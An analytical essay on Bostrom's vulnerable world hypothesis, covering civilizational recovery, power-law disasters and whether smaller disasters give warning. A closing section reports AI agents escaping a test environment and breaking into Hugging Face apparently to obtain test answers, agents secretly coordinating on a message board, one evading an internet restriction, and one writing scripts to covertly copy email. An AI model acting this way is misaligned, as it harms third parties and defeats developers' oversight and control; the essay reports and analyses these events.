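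Measuring a society's resilience in advance is a possible substitute. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes tracing how a shock might come about, then choosing indicators of the society's ability to deal with it. It also notes disagreement about whether resilience means coping, which preserves a society as it is, or adapting, which may require changing it. AI complicates this because it can be both the threat and the protection, as when defenders use AI against cyberattacks.

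Indicators of preparedness can mislead, because a country may have laboratories and plans but not use them well. In October 2019 a widely cited international index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. Some later analyses that adjusted for age and undercounting found that the index matched outcomes better, though the United States remained an exception.

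### Technologies that may have no defence

Bostrom replies that speeding up protective technologies is not a general solution, because some destructive technologies may be much easier to develop than any protection against them. He adds that attackers may keep their advantage even at what he calls technological maturity, when people have come about as close as they ever could to full control over nature.

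Nuclear weapons are some evidence for his view. More than 80 years after Hiroshima, nobody has a reliable shield against a large nuclear attack. People lived with measles for much longer before they had a vaccine, but a state can respond to a missile shield by building more missiles, and a virus can't respond to a vaccine that way. Even so, people have kept nuclear weapons from devastating civilization so far by guarding the materials and through treaties, deterrence and probably luck. Apart from luck, these are defences of a sort that depend on the society rather than the technology.

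Easy nukes would remove most of these defences, because anyone could get the materials, but spreading people out would still help. With the earlier figure of 8,200 attackers, each attack would have to kill 150,000 people on average to cause devastation. If nobody lived in a town of more than 50,000, and each attack destroyed one town, the attacks would kill at most 410 million people, or 5 per cent of humanity, which is too few to count as devastation. But the world would have to give up its cities, which might well halve world output for more than a decade and so count as devastation by Bostrom's other test. The attackers could also strike again and raise the death toll.

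The relational view therefore doesn't refute Bostrom, whose definition of a black ball already takes into account the state of the society that invents it. He and his critics disagree about which changes to that society would be enough to protect it. For measles, vaccination and ordinary public health were enough. If nothing can limit an attack once it begins, society has to prevent it. And no arrangement of society makes any difference once somebody has switched on a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

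## Could civilization recover, and should that affect how a technology is classed?

A society that fails to prevent or limit a disaster may recover for good, recover and then suffer the same disaster again, or never recover. An objector who calls a technology gray because people can repair the damage is assuming that the recovery will last.

Whether a recovery lasts depends partly on what caused the disaster. An asteroid leaves nothing behind that could cause a second strike. An engineered plague may die out, but somebody could make it again if the method survives. In the "easy nukes" scenario, recovery brings the danger back because the survivors remember how to build the bombs. Bostrom adds that forgetting would only delay the danger, since physicists would rediscover the method once they returned to nuclear research.

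Suppose that a civilization with a dangerous technology has a chance s of finding protection before disaster strikes, and that after each disaster it has a chance r of rebuilding to the same point and trying again. The chance that it ends up safe is

P(safe) = s / (1 − r(1 − s))

If s is 20 per cent and r is 90 per cent, the civilization has a 71 per cent chance of ending up safe, but it goes through nearly three disasters on average. If r is 50 per cent, the chance of safety falls to 33 per cent. If protection is so hard to find that s is 1 per cent, even a civilization that rebuilds nine times out of ten has only a 9 per cent chance, because it keeps recreating the same danger.

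### Plague, bombing and economic collapse

Europe after the Black Death is the best-known case of a continent that lost a large share of its people and recovered. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *Pandemics and Cities*, put the loss at 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. Using plague mortality data for individual cities, they found that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average. Some did much better than others, and people moved back even to places with very high mortality if the land was good or trade routes ran nearby. England as a whole did not regain its 1348 population until the seventeenth century.

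After the Black Death, survivors' incomes rose long before the population recovered. Stuttaford, in *The Black Death's Economic 'Dividend'*, quotes the historian Helen Carr, who writes that disposable incomes were 30 per cent higher than before the plague. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, review the research and agree that wages and income per head rose after a very disruptive start, but say the rise lasted only in some parts of Europe.

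The usual explanation is that fewer people now shared the same land. Suppose that losing 1 per cent of the workers reduces a farming economy's output by about 0.6 per cent. If 40 per cent of them die, total output falls by 26 per cent and output per person rises by 23 per cent. Whether a society has recovered can therefore depend on whether we measure population, total output or average income. A modern economy probably wouldn't see the same rise in average income, because its income depends much less on land and much more on large numbers of specialists who trade with each other.

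The bombing of Japan destroyed buildings and factories more than it reduced the national population. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein found that this large temporary shock did not permanently change the size of cities. Most of the bombed cities regained their old rank among Japanese cities within about 15 years. In a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, they found that a city typically recovered its population, its share of the country's manufacturing and even the particular industries it had before.

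In the extreme case of Hiroshima, about 140,000 people died and the bomb damaged or destroyed 90 per cent of the buildings, yet a bank reopened and some trains ran within days, and the population returned to its earlier level within a decade. These figures come from Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, which draws mostly on the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024) adds that the pattern of homes and businesses within the city returned to its pre-war state within five years, although the bomb had flattened the centre and spared the outskirts.

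According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, the Tokyo neighbourhoods that suffered the worst firebombing were still slightly worse off than others decades later, and less likely to have an official neighbourhood association.

The larger limitation is that the cities recovered in a country where most people had survived. *Demographic impact of WWII in Japan* (2015) cites an estimate that the war killed about 4 per cent of the pre-war population. People returned from the countryside and overseas, the national government still functioned, and American aid helped feed the population. After a worldwide collapse, no undamaged country would be left to send help.

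Economic disasters are usually shallower and shorter than the ones that worry Bostrom. The economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa collected national records going back to 1870 and counted every fall of at least 10 per cent in output or consumption as a disaster. The average fall was a little over 20 per cent and took about three and a half years to reach its lowest point. Getting back to the old level took longer.

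By the usual estimates, Germany's output dropped by about two thirds between 1944 and 1946, one of the deepest falls in any rich country. It stayed below half of its wartime peak for about three years and passed that peak in the mid-1950s. Even a worldwide fall like this would not have lasted long enough to count as devastation under the economic half of Bostrom's definition.

Older collapses lasted much longer. In his review of the research, Jehn (2024) reports that most population declines in early societies took between 100 and 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had gone through frequent declines tended to recover faster. Jehn suspects that modern civilization might therefore recover more slowly, since it has little experience of decline. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its ancient peak population, which it passed only in the 1930s.

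### Depth and duration

A disaster's economic cost depends on both how far output falls and how long it stays down. If world output halves overnight and then recovers evenly over ten years, the shortfall averages 25 per cent, and the world loses 2.5 years' worth of normal output. If output instead falls by only 10 per cent but stays that far below normal permanently, the world loses a tenth of a year's normal output every year. That loss also reaches 2.5 years' worth after 25 years, and it keeps growing.

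| What happens to output | Years of output lost after 10 years | After 25 years | After 100 years | Meets Bostrom's GDP test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves, then recovers evenly over 10 years | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Falls by 10 per cent permanently | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | No |
| Falls by 55 per cent for 11 years, then returns at once | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | Yes |

Bostrom's test requires output to fall by more than half for over a decade. The first case fails because output begins to recover immediately. The permanent 10 per cent fall fails because it is too shallow, though after about 60 years the total output lost is as large as in the case that passes.

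Economists usually give less weight to later losses. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a permanent 10 per cent fall in output equals a loss of 3.3 years of today's output, compared with 5.2 years for the case that passes the test. Discounting makes Bostrom's focus on depth look more reasonable. Depth also matters because a sudden halving of output could cause famine and war in a way that a slow 10 per cent shortfall would not.

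In these examples, output returns to the path it would have followed without the disaster. People often use "recovery" in a weaker sense, to mean that output has returned to its level before the disaster. If an economy would have grown by 2 per cent a year but takes ten years to regain its old level, it is still 18 per cent poorer than it would have been. If it then goes back to growing at 2 per cent, it never closes that gap.

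### How many survivors would be enough

None of these cases comes close to a worldwide collapse of food, power and transport. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers three such disasters. She thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed, very unlikely if 90 per cent died in something like a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died, leaving about 800,000 people.

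Rodriguez argues that the food left in shops and warehouses would feed a smaller population for one to ten years, which would give people time to learn how to farm. Many would already know how. She estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today, and expects that more than 50 million would have the skills, land and tools to carry on after half of humanity died.

Survivors would also live in scattered groups, so the same drought or flood would not hit all of them. Suppose that 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000.

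Rodriguez says this estimate assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', and the assumption matters a great deal. A 5 per cent chance of something that killed every group, such as a climate in which nobody could grow food, would raise the risk of extinction to at least 5 per cent, more than 150 times her estimate. Groups that avoided each other for fear of disease could also become too small to last. Rodriguez puts the smallest viable population at between 100 and 1,000 people. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates from 150 to 40,000, and points out that people count only if they live close enough to have children together. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors worldwide.

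Survivors' lack of skills might be a bigger problem than their small numbers. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 fit, well-supplied explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Luke Kemp, who led the climate study that defined "global decimation risk", makes a similar point about whole societies in his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*. He argues that past collapses often left ordinary people better off because the states that fell had lived by taking from them. People grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell, for example. But he expects a global collapse now to be far worse, since most people no longer know how to produce their own food and governments could use nuclear weapons to fight over what is left.

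Kemp and Rodriguez are partly talking about different people. A collapse would be hardest on city dwellers in rich countries, while farmers in poor countries who already grow their family's food would have a much better chance of surviving. But Kemp is right that this group is shrinking as more people move to cities.

### Coal, books and luck

Surviving is much easier than rebuilding an industrial economy. Farming at least seems likely to return. People in several parts of the world invented it independently within a few thousand years after the last ice age, and survivors would start with better crops than the first farmers had. Baum and colleagues think there is only a small chance that people who lost agriculture would never recover it, though exhausted soils, scarce phosphorus and a warmer climate could slow them down.

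Industry is the more doubtful step because it began only once, in Britain, and then spread. Baum and colleagues suspect that Britain may have needed a lucky combination of expensive labour, cheap energy, science and suitable institutions to industrialize. Rome, China and other advanced farming civilizations never industrialized. In what they call a tentative sketch, Baum and colleagues estimate that industry, if lost, would be about as likely to return as not.

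Rodriguez is far more optimistic in a separate draft. She published it more than two years after writing it, warning that parts are likely to be substantially wrong. She notes that the world was so connected by the eighteenth century that British methods spread before anyone else had time to industrialize independently. We would therefore see only one industrial revolution even if they were fairly easy. Song China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and fast-growing iron production before its growth stalled in the thirteenth century, and some historians think it came close to an industrial revolution.

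She estimates that an industrial revolution might take about 10,000 years on average after farming begins, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. Then she estimates how much the remains of our civilization would speed things up:

| What differs after a collapse | Effect on the speed of recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Natural resources and leftover machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
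| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors makes recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years in the optimistic case, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic case. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor that Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be between half as fast and nine times as fast, and the optimistic range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

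Rodriguez concludes that humanity would have a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of returning to a technological civilization. She gets this figure by comparing the length of the recovery with the risk of natural extinction, which she takes to be about one in 870,000 a year. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it assumes that people will eventually rebuild unless something like an asteroid kills them first. It leaves out wars, further man-made disasters and the possibility that industry was a fluke. Rodriguez has since become more worried about stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

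Fuel is the most concrete obstacle to recovery. The first industrial countries burned the coal that was easiest to reach, and people starting again would have to use what remains. Rodriguez answers that a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850, and that people could reach such coal without advanced technology. According to the video based on MacAskill's book, easily accessible coal is disappearing fast, and without it a world of 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialize. In the video, preserving the chance of recovery is another reason to stop burning coal now.

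Charcoal could replace some of the coal. But an acre of well-managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as one ton of coal. Replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken some 50 million acres of woodland, nearly all the land in Great Britain. Turning the wood into charcoal would also waste much of its energy. A small population would have more land per person, though it would still have to move the wood.

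Baum and colleagues add that hydropower and wind would still be available and that ruined cities would be full of refined metal. But they expect that each civilization after a collapse would tend to be smaller than the last, mainly for lack of fossil fuels. Rodriguez is also less sure that resources would last through many collapses. If they ran down, r in the model of repeated disasters above would fall each time, and the chance of ending up safe would be lower than the formula gives.

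People can also lose knowledge that nobody tried to destroy. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. After the Romans, Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete, although the Pantheon was still standing. In a small population, most pupils end up a little worse than their teachers and too few are good enough to make up for the rest, so skills decay over generations.

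Rodriguez thinks books would mostly prevent this. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After the Second World War, Harvard's president James Conant asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because news of it could have caused panic and partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive anyway. Books are much less help with skills that people learn by working beside an expert, and they are no help to readers who can no longer understand the language.

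*Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum post, raises another problem, drawing on an essay by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and another by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. Both essays argue that human populations don't automatically grow. If women had 1.5 children each on average and needed 2.1 to keep the population stable, 80 million survivors would become about 3 million after ten generations. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on having enough people. But low birth rates have mostly come with contraception, schooling and city life, and a collapse would take much of that away. Birth rates seem more likely to rise at first and then fall as people become richer, in which case a civilization might stall partway through its recovery.

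### Should recoverability change the colour?

The argument that recovery should affect how a technology is classed starts from the word "destroys" in the definition of a black ball. In ordinary speech, a civilization that recovers within fifty years was not destroyed. Recoverability also matters when people decide what to give up to avoid a disaster. It would be strange to accept a permanent world government with total surveillance to avoid a temporary setback. Bostrom's own definition of existential risk already leaves out any damage that people can repair.

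The opposing view is that two billion deaths are equally bad, as deaths, whether civilization then recovers or stagnates. Rebuilding the cities does nothing for the people killed in them, and nobody thinks a massacre was less bad because the birth rate rose afterwards. This view would explain why Bostrom sets a minimum duration only for economic losses, which, unlike deaths, can be reversed.

Those who care most about the long-term future can agree that the deaths are just as bad and add Parfit's point that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* gives this as the reason the chance of rebuilding matters greatly in practice.

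Whether future generations count can change which of two technologies is worse. Suppose one would kill 2 billion people, after which civilization would certainly recover, and another would kill 100 million and carry a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization's prospects for good. Counting only people alive today, the first is about 20 times as bad. Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ possible future lives, the second has an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives and is about 50,000 times as bad. Baum and colleagues point out that ethical theories disagree about how to weigh future lives. Some count all generations equally, while others discount the future or count only people who already exist.

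*Fruit picking as an existential risk* puts such comparisons on a single scale, where extinction today is a loss of one unit and most lesser catastrophes are a loss of some fraction of one, depending on the chance of recovery. The loss can exceed one if the catastrophe leads to a future that is worse than nothing. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, commented on the video about MacAskill's book that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thought the more important question was which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. A civilization could regain its population and output under a brutal government and still have lost a great deal.

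Putting recovery into the definition also creates a practical problem. Baum and colleagues give lost industry about even odds of returning, while Rodriguez gave recovery at least a 97 per cent chance. If a ball counted as black only when recovery was unlikely, a technology that wiped out industry would be a borderline case for Baum and colleagues and clearly gray for Rodriguez, even if they agreed on how many people it would kill. Its colour could also change because of unrelated events that altered the odds of recovery, such as the closure of a coal mine. And a gray label based on likely recovery would encourage people to accept billions of deaths because of a forecast that nobody can test.

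So it is better to keep the label unchanged and record the prospects for recovery beside it. Those prospects matter for deciding which of two devastating technologies to prevent first, and how much food, seed and knowledge to store. A technology that can cause devastation again deserves a worse rating than one that can't, even if both would kill the same number of people the first time.

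## Do smaller disasters give warning before larger ones?

If a new technology can do harm of every size, its first accidents and attacks will probably be moderate, and society will have time to respond before the worst happens. Writers on catastrophic risk use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster or near miss that reveals a danger before its worst form occurs.

Bostrom doubts the hope that smaller disasters will give warning before larger ones. Somebody who held it, he writes, could let the world "continue its sweet slumber" and trust it to jump out of bed when the alarm rang. If warnings are reliable, nobody needs to reorganize policing and world politics to guard against a black ball that nobody has seen.

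### How many warnings to expect

Under the power laws that fit past disasters, there are roughly 10^α events above a tenth of a given size for every event above that size. With α = 0.5, close to the figure for wars, that is about 3. With α = 1.4, close to the figure for terrorist attacks, it is about 25. These counts include the large event itself, so there are about 2 moderate events for each large one in the first case and 24 in the second.

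The order also matters. If events happen independently, the chance that the first one above a tenth of the size is already above the full size is 1/10^α, which is 32 per cent for α = 0.5 and 4 per cent for α = 1.4. And a moderate event that does come first helps only if people finish responding before a large one follows. Suppose that the response takes T years and that large events happen λ times a year on average. Then:

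P(response in time) = (1 − 10^(−α)) × e^(−λT)

If the response takes ten years, the results are:

| α | Events above a tenth of the size, per large event | Chance that the first is already large | Response in time, if a large event comes every 50 years | Response in time, if one comes every 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 32% | 56% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 20% | 66% | 29% |
| 1.4 | 25 | 4% | 79% | 35% |

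A thin tail makes an early warning more likely but doesn't give people more time to act on it. When a large event comes every ten years, going from the heaviest tail in the table to the thinnest raises the chance of a timely response by only 10 percentage points. If people could respond in two years instead of ten, the last column would match the one before it.

A society that took drastic measures after every smaller disaster would usually be overreacting. With α = 1.4, 24 of every 25 events above a tenth of the full size stay below the full size. In 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a rare paralysing illness, more than would be expected by chance. Officials who remember such an episode may hesitate to act on the next warning.

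### Why a new technology may skip the small events

These ratios come from hundreds of different wars, epidemics and attacks, and a single invention could have a quite different spread of harms. In two of the five equally likely cases behind Bostrom's log-uniform prior, a weapon that worked as intended would kill at least a billion people on its first use. The weaker weapons on the list are alternatives to the stronger ones, not early versions of them, so they would not necessarily come first.

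In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, a single release of the pathogen kills billions, so only failed attempts could give warning. He also imagines a climate in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply. By the time anybody could see the harm, the gases would already be in the air.

The only warning of a hidden physical hazard might come from calculations. In a scenario that Bostrom calls "Castle Bravissimo", the first nuclear explosion ignites the atmosphere because physicists have made a mistake as easy to make as the one about lithium before the Castle Bravo test. He then supposes that they had found a 1 per cent chance of this and needed another ten years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany wouldn't, so they might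 have gone ahead despite a warning that everybody understood.

New weapons often work badly at first. If anyone ever builds a pandemic weapon, years of failed attempts may well precede it, but they would give warning only if somebody recognized them. In 1993 members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless strain and nobody fell ill. The neighbours complained only about the smell, and the police did not learn it was anthrax until after they arrested members of the cult in 1995.

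The formula also treats events as independent, but attackers may copy each other. If they do, a smaller attack that serves as a warning would also shorten the time left to respond.

### Hours to act and years to build

Bostrom accepts that spectacular warning shots could build support for extreme measures. In his "easy nukes" scenario, he expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly back a policy that locked up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He thinks most people would also see universal surveillance as overwhelmingly urgent. He warns that the will to act may never appear for dangers without such undeniable evidence.

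Second, he argues that the support may come too late. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing an article and a blogger chasing page views explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The lead time could be hours or days, while a reliable system for watching everybody would take many years to build, even once it had political support.

Bostrom thinks treaties would be slow too. Governments have to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions, and a few holdouts can delay all this for decades. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. He adds that a clear warning could even come after the deadline, because people may be able to deny the danger or because explaining it in public would teach others how to cause it.

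In the formula above, "easy nukes" makes λ so large that the chance of responding in time is practically zero when T is measured in years. The argument is much weaker for slow harms. In his "worse global warming" scenario, emissions take time to accumulate, governments can hold polluters responsible afterwards, and a few who escape do little harm. Whether society can safely wait for a warning therefore depends on the type of vulnerability.

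### What followed real warnings

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed what nuclear weapons could do while the United States had only a handful of them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempts at control that followed, when proposals that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. In March 1946, a report for the State Department proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mining and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute support for the plan to fear of atomic war, the experience of the Second World War, enthusiasm for new international institutions and the prestige of the scientists who backed it.

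The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations that June. The Baruch Plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up much. The Soviet Union replied with a plan under which countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, when only the United States had any. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, any of which could have been enough. In their account, by the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet government also valued the talks mainly for that.

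The use of the bomb served as a warning, but it also led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project and Britain to restart one. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. According to a 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957 was a much weaker substitute for the original idea. Los Alamos National Laboratory, however, says the Baruch Plan influenced today's nuclear safeguards.

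The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 frightened people in a different way. Its fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and more than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers paused their tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and exploded a bomb more than three times as powerful as Bravo. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, nine years after Bravo and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It greatly reduced fallout, the harm that Bravo had made visible, but it allowed underground tests, and the arsenals kept growing for another two decades.

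Governments acted much faster on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Every country later joined, and production of the gases the protocol controls has fallen by about 99 per cent.

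The effort to control CFCs succeeded in large part because the problem was relatively manageable. Few companies made CFCs, substitutes could be developed, and the damage built up over decades. Diplomats had also agreed on a framework treaty two months before the news of the Antarctic ozone hole, which gave them a starting point. Almost none of these conditions applied to nuclear weapons in 1946.

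The Japanese authorities misread the warning from Aum Shinrikyo's first deadly nerve-agent attack. In June 1994 members of the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police suspected a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas. Nine months later the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Japan banned sarin within weeks and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that year. The United States began training its cities' emergency services for chemical and biological attacks.

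The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. In response, Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens and paid for new vaccines and drugs, and the number of high-security biological laboratories grew. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists doubt that the evidence settles the case, but if the FBI was right, the growth in laboratories gave more people the kind of access he had used.

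Covid-19 was both a disaster that killed millions of people and a warning of worse pandemics. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the disease appeared. They left the hardest part, the rules for sharing samples of new pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex that they had to agree on before any country could sign the treaty.

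Governments have sometimes learned more from smaller outbreaks. In 2015 another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people in South Korea. Embarrassed by its poor handling of testing, the government changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, South Korea had an approved test within weeks, and it recorded only about 900 deaths from the disease that year. Covid-19 closely resembled MERS, which made the lesson easy to apply.

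### Focusing events and near misses

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that draws public attention to a problem a focusing event. In his book *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He found that much of the response depends on whether an organized group is ready to push for change. Scientists and engineers had proposals ready for use after an earthquake, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress, which passed a law on oil spills 17 months later. Organization and a detailed proposal are not always enough, since the atomic scientists of 1946 had both.

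Near misses are harder to learn from than disasters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. They studied decisions about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

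Organizations make a similar mistake. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. At NASA, for example, foam struck the space shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts.

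People disagree about how close the Cold War came to nuclear war partly because they interpret near misses differently. The same false alarms can be taken as evidence that the safeguards worked or that people were lucky. Someone who takes the first view will feel safer after each false alarm.

But near misses don't always make people complacent. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed soon afterwards. Dow and Cutter found no evidence that the earlier false alarm had produced a "cry wolf" effect. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses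 in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses in which it wasn't.

### AI agents outside their tests

In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the episode lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, nearly a week after it ended. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Later that month another developer, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during tests it had set up wrongly.

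*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarizes an investigation by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart collaborated on a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to discover the collaboration. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board. The missed warning fits the research on airlines, since an agent posting messages did no obvious harm.

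The first responses came quickly. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a proposal in Congress to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an inquiry into several developers. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

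Binding rules have been slower. The heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but it relies mostly on voluntary measures such as safety audits. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story from early December, nearly five months after the attack, reports that Congress still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain. Five months is short compared with the nine years between Castle Bravo and the test ban, but AI developers release new models every few months.

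Some of the ideas under discussion are older than the attack, as Birkland's work would lead one to expect. One of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, would allow emergency orders against dangerous models, and its sponsor introduced it in June, the month before the attack, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another event may have influenced Congress more. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher was the main motive for bipartisan Senate talks on a bill.

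Public concern about AI is high, but it is hard to tell how much of it is about agents escaping control. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", and in an exit poll at the November elections, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, which suggests that many were concerned about electricity bills and land use. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own.

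In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China had also agreed to hold talks on AI. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* describes their agreement to set up a direct channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Such a channel could turn an accident in one country into a warning for both, provided each is willing to admit to its accidents.

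On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a new incident, in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. This is a near miss of the kind Tinsley and her colleagues studied, and people can see it as a harmless event or as one that almost caused harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes the second view of such events. He says AI systems have so far escaped control only in cyberspace, but the same thing could easily happen in financial markets.

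Other experts worry more about military use. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the written statements from their talks don't mention this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, who expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until one is catastrophic enough to make everybody reconsider. Before that happens, he wants governments to work out concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

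## Can many moderate harms add up to a catastrophe when discovery speeds up?

The 1918 influenza killed about 3 per cent of humanity, far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Six disasters of that size within a few years would kill about 17 per cent. If they were spread over six centuries, each would still be terrible, but births would make up the loss before the next one. So gray balls alone could devastate a civilization that drew them fast enough.

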